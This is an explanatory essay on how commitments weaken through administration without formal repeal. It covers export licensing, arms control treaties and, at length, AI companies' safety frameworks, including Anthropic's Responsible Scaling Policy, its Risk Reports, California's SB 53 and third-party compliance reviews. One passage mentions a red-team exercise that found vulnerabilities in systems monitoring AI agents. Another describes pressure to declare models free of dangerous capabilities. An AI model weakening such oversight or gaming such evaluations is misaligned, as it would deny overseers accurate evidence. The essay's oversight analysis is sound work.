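# Detecting commitments that are weakened through administration rather than formal repeal

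## How a commitment can weaken while its text stays the same

Administrative erosion is the weakening of a commitment through decisions about how to apply it, while its text stays the same. The commitment might be a law that restricts the sale of military technology, a treaty that caps the number of missiles, or a company's published promise to test its AI models for dangerous abilities before release. To apply such commitments, officials decide who gets a permit, lawyers decide what a phrase covers, and managers decide how many inspectors to hire. An overseer is whoever checks that others keep the commitment, which may be a treaty party, a regulator, a legislature, an auditor, a company board or an outside watchdog. An overseer who reads the text every year and finds it unchanged can miss the erosion entirely.

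### Four routes

An invented rule shows how this happens. Suppose a country adopts the following sentence:

> No firm may export a precision furnace to Country X without a licence from the Export Office. The Office shall refuse a licence where it finds a significant risk of military use, shall inspect every exported furnace once a year, and may make exceptions in urgent cases.

The furnaces can harden turbine blades or missile parts, and the country wants to keep them out of Country X's missile programme. A licence is case-by-case permission for something a rule otherwise restricts. In the first year, the Office receives 100 licence applications and refuses 40, and its inspectors visit all 60 furnaces sold.

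With lenient licensing, officials follow the same procedure but judge applications less strictly. By the fourth year, the Office receives 100 applications from much the same kinds of buyer and refuses three. Every file still contains a completed form and a signed finding of no significant risk. An official could defend almost any single approval, so the change is visible only when someone compares the files.

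An exception is a decision that the rule does not apply to a given case, person, system or period. A waiver is an exception for a requirement that somebody has failed to meet. The Office first uses the urgent-cases clause for a maker of hospital equipment whose only furnace has burned out. Later it declares all replacement orders urgent, and after that all orders from established customers. Nobody asks about military use for the excepted sales, so there is no finding about risk to check, as there would be even with a carelessly granted licence.

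Reinterpretation changes what a commitment requires without changing its words. For example, a lawyer at the Export Office might write a memo concluding that "military use" means use by the armed forces, so that a private company making missile casings under contract now counts as a civilian buyer. One memo can change hundreds of decisions, and the officials who follow it may do so in good faith.

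Finally, officials can leave duties undone. The Office loses four of its five inspectors and does not replace them, so visits fall from 60 a year to nine and then stop. This is the hardest kind of weakening to detect from outside, because it produces no approval, exception or memo.

The routes also reinforce one another. The memo on "military use" raises the approval rate even though no official has become more lenient. Once inspections stop, the Office no longer learns where the furnaces went, so it receives no evidence that could contradict its findings of low risk.

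### Revision, cheating and adaptation

Formal revision openly changes the text of a commitment through the established procedure. If a legislature deletes a rule's inspection duty, the rule may end up weaker than neglect would have left it, but opponents know what changed, when it changed, and who voted for it.

Secret cheating depends on hiding facts. A firm might label a furnace as a bakery oven, or an inspector might file a report on a visit that never took place, and neither has a defence once the facts come out. Officials who erode a rule have the authority to apply it, and they can usually defend their decisions by saying that they assessed the risk, that the clause permits exceptions, or that lawyers approved their reading. Even once the facts are collected, which may mean searching hundreds of files, people can still dispute whether the conduct fits the commitment. The two can also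 occur together, since a firm can cheat more easily when the responsible office has stopped inspecting.

Reasonable adaptation is much harder to separate from erosion. If Country X closes its missile plant and lets foreign experts confirm it, the Export Office should approve more furnaces. If the Office replaces yearly visits with tamper-proof sensors that report from each furnace every hour, it breaks the letter of the inspection duty but serves its purpose better. Mahoney and Thelen, in *Explaining Institutional Change*, a 2010 volume on how institutions change by small steps, distinguish people who break the letter of a rule to sustain its spirit from people who exploit the letter while violating the spirit. Literal compliance is therefore limited evidence of whether a commitment has weakened.

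Discretion can also make a rule stronger. Mahoney and Thelen cite Robert Lieberman's history of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress created in 1964 with deliberately weak powers. The commission's officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts interpreted the law broadly. Together they turned a weak statute into one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

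The test therefore has to be whether the commitment still serves its makers' purpose as well as it once did. Informed people can disagree about the answer. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their 2005 book on rich democracies, Streeck and Thelen complained that scholars tended to code every change they observed as a minor adjustment that kept the existing system going. They distinguished small changes that preserve an institution from small changes that add up to a different one. Thelen (2009), in *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies*, applied that distinction to Germany's system of coordinated wage bargaining and training, and found that one camp called the changes adaptive while another, looking at many of the same developments, called them transformative. An overseer can make the mistake of treating every change as a minor adjustment, or of treating every adjustment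 as decay. Being suspicious does not protect against the second mistake.

### Why an actor would erode a rule instead of repealing it

The main explanation comes from research on welfare states. In the 1990s the political scientist Paul Pierson compared Britain and the United States and found that conservative governments had kept the basic structure of social programmes. The programmes were popular, and cuts imposed large losses on organised groups while giving everyone else only small gains. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, agreed that most American programmes had formally survived, but argued that they covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced. He said researchers had missed this because they looked for changes in formal rules.

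According to Hacker, the actor's choice depends on how easily it can get what it wants within the existing policy and how hard that policy would be to replace. When the policy is hard to replace and leaves room for manoeuvre, working within it makes sense even for someone who dislikes the policy. To sell more furnaces, a trade minister could try to repeal the furnace rule, but that would require a parliamentary majority, a public debate about arming Country X and a recorded vote. Raising the approval rate instead might take one conversation with the head of the Export Office.

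*Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) describes two ways a policy's effects can change while its text stays the same. Conversion occurs when political actors redirect a policy toward purposes beyond its original intent. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to break up business trusts "in restraint of trade", but corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organising restrained trade too. Drift occurs when political actors keep a policy as it is while changing circumstances alter its effects. The US minimum wage is not linked to inflation, so it loses value as prices rise, and people who want it lower need only prevent an update.

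Hacker's example of drift began with a clause that almost nobody noticed in a 1974 federal law on workplace benefits. It barred states from regulating health plans that employers financed directly. Companies rushed to set up such plans. Employers could then keep state regulators away by blocking any revision of the clause, which was fairly easy because they were strong lobbyists and the subject was complex.

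Reinterpreting the furnace rule is an almost pure case of conversion. The missed inspections are harder to classify. Mahoney and Thelen count lax enforcement as drift, citing the US workplace safety agency, which has enforced the same laws with widely varying vigour under different presidents. In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker (2020) use the word only when the rules and their interpretation stay the same while the outside world changes, though they acknowledge that drift and conversion often overlap.

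Drift can also happen when every official applies the rule faithfully. Suppose a new laser tool does everything the furnace did. The rule covers only furnaces, so Country X buys lasers, and the rule protects less than before. This is administrative erosion only if somebody had a duty to keep the list of controlled goods current and neglected it.

### When to expect erosion

This work predicts erosion where repeal is hard, officials have discretion and the effects are hard to see. Repeal is harder when more people must agree to it. Discretion depends largely on wording and on who carries out the policy. Hacker contrasts public pensions, whose detailed formulas make them nearly automatic, with tax breaks for workplace benefits, which leave employers to decide what to offer and to whom. In the furnace rule, "significant risk" gives officials far more discretion than "once a year". As for visibility,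 Galvin and Hacker note that blocking an update is harder to trace to anyone than rewriting a law. Critics also have to argue that things would have gone differently had the policy kept up. It is hard, for example, to identify a missile that a stricter Export Office would have prevented.

The prediction is weaker than it looks, though. Hacker sorted cases by how hard formal change is and how much discretion a policy allows. Mahoney and Thelen used a modified version of his grid but filled in every cell differently.

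| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal change is hard** | Hacker: drift. Mahoney and Thelen: layering (new rules added beside the old) | Hacker: conversion. Mahoney and Thelen: drift |
| **Formal change is easy** | Hacker: layering. Mahoney and Thelen: displacement (new rules replace the old) | Hacker: formal revision. Mahoney and Thelen: conversion |

Some of the disagreement is verbal, since Mahoney and Thelen use "drift" more broadly. The substantive disagreement is about veto power. Mahoney and Thelen assume that people who can block a repeal can also block a new way of applying the rule, which makes active conversion difficult. Hacker's grid treats the two as separate obstacles. Which view fits depends on the institution. A parliamentary committee that must approve amendments but never sees a licence file can stop a repeal but not lenient licensing. A treaty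 partner with a seat on the body that settles disputed meanings is better placed to stop both. The top right cell matters most to an overseer, and there the two accounts agree on the essential point, that the text survives and its effect changes.

Measurement is a more basic difficulty. Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, argued that the literature had named drift, conversion and layering without giving clear indicators to tell them apart, and proposed some. Van der Heijden and Kuhlmann (2017), in *Studying Incremental Institutional Change*, reviewed a decade of empirical studies that used the theory and found considerable support for complaints that its concepts are unclear, its picture of the people involved is too static and its analytical power is low. Scholars had tried to fix the concepts by stretching them and adding new ones, which made matters worse. The theory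 is a good guide to where an overseer should look, but it gives no estimate of how likely erosion is in a particular case.

Galvin and Hacker studied what drift leads to, so they chose four areas of American policy where it had occurred. Their case studies therefore cannot show how often rules in similar conditions hold firm. They did find that erosion may not stay hidden, because people who lose from it organise and new groups form around the problems it creates. Major legislation eventually followed in health care and welfare, but not in labour law or disability insurance.

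Intent is uncertain too. Hacker allows that drift may be inadvertent, and an export office can stop inspecting because its budget shrank and nobody noticed. Administrative erosion, as defined here, does not require a bad motive. An overseer can establish that a commitment has weakened without proving that anyone wanted it to, although motive may well affect the response.

### Where the problem arises

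Export licensing is the real-world counterpart of the furnace rule. Governments use it to control foreign sales of weapons and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A regulation lists goods, destinations and sometimes named buyers. An exporter applies for a licence, and officials approve it, approve it with conditions or refuse it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system for dual-use goods, including advanced AI chips. Its regulations also contain standing exceptions, under which some shipments need no individual licence.

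In an arms control treaty, states agree to limit or give up certain weapons. New START, for example, capped the deployed strategic nuclear warheads of the United States and Russia at 1,550 each. Parties to such treaties may exchange data, admit inspectors and raise complaints in a joint commission. Usually no court can impose an interpretation on them, so each state interprets its own duties and watches how the others interpret theirs.

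Snapback is a procedure that restores suspended restrictions unless the parties agree to keep them suspended. The best-known version is in the UN Security Council's 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. Snapback is a remedy for broken commitments, but it can also be weakened, because restored sanctions work only if governments apply them.

AI safety frameworks are the newest of these institutions. A safety framework is an AI company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards. It sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model requires further protection or review. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. The major US developers promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to maintain and follow such frameworks, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*,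 an article that draws on the work of the watchdog group the Midas Project. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require frontier developers to publish frameworks and follow them, but the companies still write the rules, run the tests and judge the results.

Amending a company's own framework is easier than repealing a statute or a treaty, so Hacker's reasoning suggests that companies would revise their commitments openly. They have often done so. Anthropic, for example, removed its pledge to pause development from the RSP in February 2026. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that a panel assembled by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that favours strong action on AI risk, had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. But Gallagher also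 describes companies that left the text unchanged and released models on disputed readings of it. Open rewrites attract headlines, which may be enough to make companies prefer this quieter approach. There is also pressure on the testing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the RSP, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result.

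## Recording what was promised before a dispute begins

Once people are arguing about whether a government or company has broken a commitment, each side has a reason to remember it differently. An overseer should therefore write down what the commitment requires while nobody has much at stake. One way to do this is with a duty table, which lists each duty and records who must act, what triggers the duty, what the actor must do and by when, what would count as evidence, which exceptions the text permits, who decides doubtful points and what the duty is for.

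Filling in the table is hard when a rule's wording is ambiguous. Under the invented furnace rule, the Export Office "shall inspect every exported furnace once a year". The actor is the Office, the trigger is an export, and the evidence is a signed report of each visit. But the rule also lets the Office "make exceptions in urgent cases", and it is unclear whether that power covers inspections or only licences. "Once a year" is also ambiguous, since a furnace shipped in December could be due a visit by New Year's Eve or by the following December. If the overseer raises both questions in the rule's first year, the Office will probably just answer them. By the fourth year, when visits have stopped, any answer will also serve to defend the Office's failure to inspect.

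Each duty needs its own row, because one sentence often contains several. The overseer should copy the exact words, note the date of the version, and leave a cell blank where the text specifies nothing, since the blanks show where officials have discretion. The purpose column usually needs evidence from outside the text, such as a minister's speech or an explanatory note. People will dispute that column most, because the test for erosion depends on it.

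### Two clauses of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. One clause requires the company to regularly publish Risk Reports, in which it assesses the catastrophic risks of its models and explains its decisions to keep developing and deploying them. Another requires it to have outsiders review the reports in certain cases. Internally, the process involves the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board.

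| | Publishing Risk Reports | External review of Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor** | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the Trust approving its choice of reviewer |
| **Trigger** | Time since the last report | The report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", or the Trust asks for a review |
| **Duty** | Publish a report covering all public models and some internal ones | Give the report, with almost nothing removed, to at least one outside reviewer and ask for public comment |
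| **Deadline** | Every three to six months, describing the position no more than 30 days before publication | Share it within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust; ask for comment within 30 days |
| **Evidence** | A dated report on the company's website | A published review, and the company's findings on both conditions |
| **Exceptions** | Redactions for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons; none for lateness | No review if either condition is missing, unless the Trust asks |
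| **Decision-maker** | None needed | The company on "highly capable"; the Officer, chief executive, board or Trust on "significantly redacted" |
| **Purpose** | A candid account of the risks and the company's readiness for them | An outside judgment that carries weight with the public and employees |

Anyone can check from the dates whether Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time, whatever their view of AI risk. Anthropic released the first report with version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026. The second came out on 14 August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of it published on ai.rud.is the next day. The reports were five months and three weeks apart, so Anthropic met the six-month deadline, and the next report is due by 14 February 2027. The August report described the position on 15 July, 30 days before publication, which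 was the maximum gap the policy allowed. These checks cover only timing, so a report with nothing useful in it could also pass.

External review depends on two judgments, both made by people within Anthropic's governance. A model is "highly capable" if the company concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. It can conclude this either because its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or because AI progress has doubled in pace, or is expected to, for reasons that plausibly include automated research. A report is "significantly redacted" if someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with it. Any one of the four named decision-makers can make that finding, and at least 200 employees see the full report and can object, so the company would have some trouble presenting a heavily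 redacted report as complete. But an outsider cannot establish either condition from public facts alone.

Events in autumn 2026 showed how much can depend on such a judgment. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the August report with access to unpublished material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner (2026) added in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors, in an amended stock market filing, that it had now met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Its technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2,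 dated the day before, had stated that this model did not meet the threshold.

As Zinner noted, both statements can be true, but they leave a gap in the duty table. The review clause applies when a model crosses the threshold, but the doubling test measures the pace of progress across many models. If Anthropic has met the threshold without any particular model crossing it, it is unclear whether any model counts as "highly capable" and whether the next Risk Report needs a review.

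In a table near the start of the policy, Anthropic also lists what it plans to do at this threshold, including publishing Risk Reports "subject to external review" by at least one disinterested party. That entry has no condition about redactions. According to a footnote, the column only summarises commitments found elsewhere, which favours the narrower clause. An overseer should put both passages and the footnote in the duty table and ask Anthropic which reading it accepts, preferably before the February report is due.

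Anthropic has so far gone beyond the minimum, since METR also reviewed part of the first Risk Report. By contrast, Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used its power to request a review of the August report. An overseer should record voluntary reviews separately from required ones, because Anthropic could stop the voluntary ones without breaking the clause.

### Archives, redlines and changelogs

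A duty table can be no more accurate than the text it is based on, and an overseer needs to know which text was in force on the day of each decision. An archive holds dated copies of every version. A redline marks the words added or removed between two versions, and a changelog is the party's own list of its changes.

Anthropic provides all three, and some of its record-keeping is very good. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives safety goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. One entry gives the original wording of a goal to build better internal tests of its safeguards, set on 19 February 2026 with a target of 1 January 2027. It also records that Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October and removed it from the current list on 19 October. Readers can therefore still compare the result with the original promise.

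In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promises to keep past Roadmaps online, but it promises to keep only the current version of the RSP itself there. It does post the old versions, but an overseer should still save its own dated copies, because a party to a dispute should not control the only archive. By mid-2026 Anthropic had also posted redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for 2.0 or 3.0, where the largest changes occurred, although a redline of a complete rewrite would mark most of the text as changed.

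Changelogs can be uneven too. The entry for version 2.0 runs to more than a page. For 3.0, Anthropic called the update a comprehensive rewrite and linked to an announcement. That announcement, Anthropic (2026), discusses the reasons for the rewrite at length but never uses the word "pause", although the end of the pause commitment was what most critics noticed. The introduction to the new policy was more direct about ending the commitment.

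These tools catch formal revision but miss erosion. A redline of the furnace rule from its first year to its fourth would be blank.

The RSP is a real example, though not one of weakening. Its text did not change between 8 July and early December 2026, but in that time Anthropic reversed its position on whether it had met the threshold for automated research. Zinner traced the reversal by comparing three drafts of the company's stock market filing. In the October draft, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold and deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

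The finding was cautious, but an incautious one would have been just as invisible in a redline of the policy. Overseers should therefore also archive and compare the documents in which an actor describes how it applies a commitment, such as staff guidance, annual reports, filings and the technical reports that accompany new models. This method still misses decisions that nobody writes down.

### How the RSP moved from fixed tests to arguments

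Some texts give an overseer much more to record in a duty table than others do, and over three years Anthropic revised the RSP towards the kind that gives less.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set if-then rules based on "AI Safety Levels". If a model reached a certain level of ability, Anthropic had to put corresponding safeguards in place, which the policy listed in detail for the nearest levels. The company specified tests in advance and had to run them at least every three months. It had to devote 1% of computing power to drawing out a model's full abilities, and to leave a sixfold margin between the models it tested and the danger level. If its safeguards were not ready, it had to stop scaling up its models or delay releasing them.

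In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, Anthropic kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but rewrote most of the procedures for keeping it. It replaced the prespecified tests with an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also replaced the figures for computing power and margin with general requirements, and the detailed list of controls for the next safety level with overall standards. The testing interval grew from three months to six. Anthropic explained in the changelog that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too conservative, and that the three-month schedule had made teams put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality.

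Those are reasonable explanations, but the company's review of its first year under the policy shows what the old precision had been good for. Anthropic found four lapses:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days late.
- It replaced the specified tests of autonomy without amending the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- Some evaluations omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model.
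- In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. They do look minor, and an overseer would struggle to find anything so small under looser wording. In at least three of the four cases, the same conduct would have complied with version 2.0. Even under version 1.0, however, Anthropic itself found the lapses using its own records, and outsiders would need access to such evidence to benefit from a precise rule.

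Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer lists required controls for future, more capable models. The company came to regard such lists as "overly rigid" and now calls for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. That standard is mostly a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. Its own plans are more modest, and it says explicitly that the goals in its Roadmap are not hard commitments.

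| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How Anthropic judges danger** | Tests specified in advance | An affirmative case that a model is far from the threshold | Analysis in a Risk Report |
| **Safeguards for the next level** | Detailed list of controls | Standards to meet, with fewer specified controls | A strong argument, recommended for the whole industry |
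| **If safeguards are not ready** | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | Pause, unless a rival is crossing the threshold without equivalent safeguards | No general duty to pause |

If a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy required it to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level. It acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like, and it published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance organisation GovAI who were writing in a personal capacity, pointed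 out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the duty to write the case had also disappeared.

In return, outsiders gained Risk Reports, which come out on a schedule, cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and explain why the company decided to go ahead. Overseers can check more of the procedure than before, but they have mostly lost the ability to show from agreed facts that Anthropic has reached a threshold that requires a particular safeguard. Two competent people can read the same argument and disagree about whether it is strong, and Anthropic conceded in the policy that views of good risk assessment may differ widely.

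### The dispute over version 3.0

Many people saw the pause commitment as the core of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models unless the company's safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that other people had relied on, and had made its next promises harder to trust. Much of his evidence concerned what employees had said about the policy. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and pointed to bold type on the second page. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him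 more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. In his view, Anthropic gained a great deal from that impression because it persuaded people to stop objecting to the company's work.

The old policy already allowed exceptions. Williams and Freund noted that version 1.0 had a narrow one for an "extreme emergency". Version 2.0 had a broader one, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Mowshowitz thought version 3.0 was still a large change, because it let Anthropic cross a threshold first instead of only following a reckless rival.

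Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy. Models had entered a "zone of ambiguity" in which tests could not show whether the risk was low or high. Politics had turned against regulation. And one company could not meet the highest requirements alone, since the research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible. Anthropic added that it could have defined the later safety levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. In other words, it had considered leaving the wording of the promise intact while weakening what it required, and chose to revise the text instead.

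Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and took much of the responsibility for it, also defended it. He argued that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the RSP, and that binding promises about a fast-changing technology are hard to get right. He also wanted to remove the pressure on Anthropic to find that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. He expected ambitious but achievable public goals to motivate staff better than requirements that nobody knew how to meet. He accepted that the new text does not force a company to write a good Risk Report, but thought that outsiders could compare companies' reports and embarrass those with poor ones.

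Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to agree with it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the commitment and actually pause, which would make it fall behind. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise nobody will keep. They still worried that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that other companies would copy the retreat without the transparency.

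The two camps are closer than the argument suggests. Mowshowitz agreed that breaking a commitment openly shows more integrity than breaking it silently later, and Habryka thought the old policy unworkable. Both wanted Anthropic to face consequences for having promised too much. They seem right, because honesty is a good reason to abandon a promise openly but does not compensate people who relied on it. For an overseer, the open revision was plainly better than a silent breach, because it fixed the date of the change and made the old and new texts easy to compare. But the new text is also easier for Anthropic to weaken, since the company can lower its standard for a "strong argument" without changing the wording.

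The episode also shows that a duty table should record what employees say about a commitment as well as the official text. If someone had recorded in 2023 the bold-type pause clause, the company's right to revise it, and what employees were telling people about each, there would have been much less to argue about in 2026.

On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive had announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). This complicates the critics' case and supports Karnofsky's view that a company can hold back without a binding promise. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real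 cost, but the pause is too recent to settle that, and it covers general release, not development. Version 3.4 requires a pause only in a few scenarios that depend on what competitors are doing, so Anthropic could also resume releases without breaking it.

### How California makes a company's own framework binding

Until 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework mainly risked embarrassment. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) added legal penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

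Under the act as signed, such a company must publish a framework on its website. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects its unreleased models from theft. The act requires the company to comply with whatever it publishes, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it does not prescribe what the thresholds or safeguards should be.

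The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of making a material change. Anthropic sets itself a stricter deadline, promising to publish each new version of the RSP on or before the day it takes effect. The act also bars materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. When a company redacts a document that the act requires it to publish, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted information for five years.

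Breaking any of these duties, including the duty to follow the framework, can cost a company up to $1 million for each violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Only California's Attorney General can bring a case, so a watchdog group or competitor with good evidence has to persuade that office to act.

SB 53 deals with formal revision fairly well, because a company that weakens its framework must do so in public and give a reason. The act is less effective against weakening through administration, because making a promise binding does not make it more precise. The Attorney General can point to a missed date if a framework contains a deadline, but if a duty begins only when the company concludes that a model is dangerous, the Attorney General has to challenge that conclusion or the company's reading of its own words, as in the dispute over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The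 act may encourage vagueness, since a precise promise now carries a legal risk that a vague one largely avoids.

Anthropic does not use its RSP to comply with the act. In a footnote to version 3.4, it says it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, the main one being its Frontier Compliance Framework. If Anthropic published its next Risk Report late, it would break the RSP but not necessarily California law, unless the compliance framework contains the same duty. The Attorney General could argue that the RSP also counts as a framework, because the act defines the term by what a document does, not by its title. An overseer of Anthropic therefore needs a duty table for each document, showing in each row whether a breach could bring a fine.

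## Getting evidence of how the rules are applied

A duty table lists the evidence that each duty should produce. The overseer still has to obtain it, usually from the people whose conduct is in question.

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways for the US Congress to watch the agencies that carry out its laws. In a "police patrol", Congress checks a sample of an agency's work for violations on its own initiative. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and organised groups the means to examine and challenge agency decisions, and steps in when somebody complains. McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress had good reason to prefer fire alarms. In their view, patrols are expensive and much of the time goes to decisions that bother nobody, whereas a legislator who answers an alarm gets credit from the person who raised it.

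This preference makes less sense when erosion harms no identifiable person. Under the furnace rule, a firm will complain if the Export Office refuses it a licence. If the Office approves a risky sale, the exporter and the buyer are both content, and the people whom a missile might hit years later have never heard of the licence. Complaints therefore come only from firms that were refused, and an Office that responds to them will become more lenient. A patrol can catch this erosion because it does not rely on a victim to complain. Watchdog groups and the Office's own staff can raise some alarms on the public's behalf, but only if they can see the files.

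Most overseers need several sources, because each has different gaps and different people can block it.

| Source | What it reveals | What it misses | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Routine declarations** | Totals, trends and missed deadlines | Whether individual judgments were sound | The party that files them |
| **Inspections** | Physical facts and working safeguards | The reasons for decisions; places nobody visits | The host government or site owner |
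| **Outside reviewers** | Internal data and reasoning | Whatever the party withholds | The party, through access and redaction terms |
| **Staff reports** | Shortcuts that nobody wrote down | Habits that staff consider normal | Managers, by retaliating; staff, by keeping quiet |
| **Test cases** | Different judgments on identical facts | Leniency that everyone shares | The decision-makers, by declining to take part |

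### Declarations and inspections

Declarations are the easiest evidence to obtain, but their value depends on what the form covers. Suppose the Export Office sends parliament a return every January. If the form covers only the number of licences granted, the Office can stop inspecting furnaces without ever filing a false return. If the form also covers how many inspections were due and how many took place, the Office has to report that 60 were due and none took place. The overseer should settle the form in the rule's first year, for the same reason that it should settle the duty table then. Even a complete return cannot show whether a finding of "no significant risk" was sensible.

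Inspectors can check declarations against physical facts if the host lets them in. New START allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 on-site inspections each per year. The two countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia closed its sites to American inspectors in August 2022, before inspections had resumed. Overseers can sometimes penalize a refusal. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced a policy for when a foreign government prevents it from checking how a buyer is using American goods. After 60 days, the department would put the buyer on a list that restricts exports to it, and after another 60 days it could move the buyer to its main trade blacklist.

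An inspector who finds a furnace in a missile plant does not know whether officials missed the risk, excused it or chose a definition that excluded it. Inspection is more informative about safeguards that either work or fail. In March 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not have disclosed these itself because it had not yet found them.

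### How a compliance review would work

To find out whether a company follows its own safety framework, somebody has to examine its documents and decisions. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an independent firm could do this. A compliance review checks whether the company does what its framework promises, while an adequacy review checks whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risks. The paper compares several options for each step of a compliance review and groups them into three packages.

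| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer** | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists |
| **Sources** | Organisation charts, board minutes, public documents | Also process documents, internal reports and staff interviews | Also everyday communications, system logs and technical tests |
| **Grading** | Directly against the framework's text | A short list of specific checks | A full list of specific checks |
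| **Publication** | The fact that a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for selected outsiders | A summary, with details for selected outsiders |
| **If the company fails** | No delay to its plans | Some actions wait until a few key areas comply | Some actions wait until key areas comply |
| **Timing** | Occasional | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The accounting firms have long experience with compliance work and handling secrets, but know little about advanced AI. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research understand the technology, but had never conducted a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote. Pairing an accounting firm with an evaluator provides both kinds of expertise, although each can then leave a problem for the other to deal with.

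For administrative erosion, the choice of sources matters most. Homewood and colleagues warned that reviewers who see only high-level documents may miss gaps in compliance and gradual changes in behaviour. At the Export Office, such a reviewer would see an inspection team on the organisation chart and might never learn that four of its five members had left. A review limited to high-level documents is therefore close to useless for detecting erosion, yet the company could still announce that it had passed.

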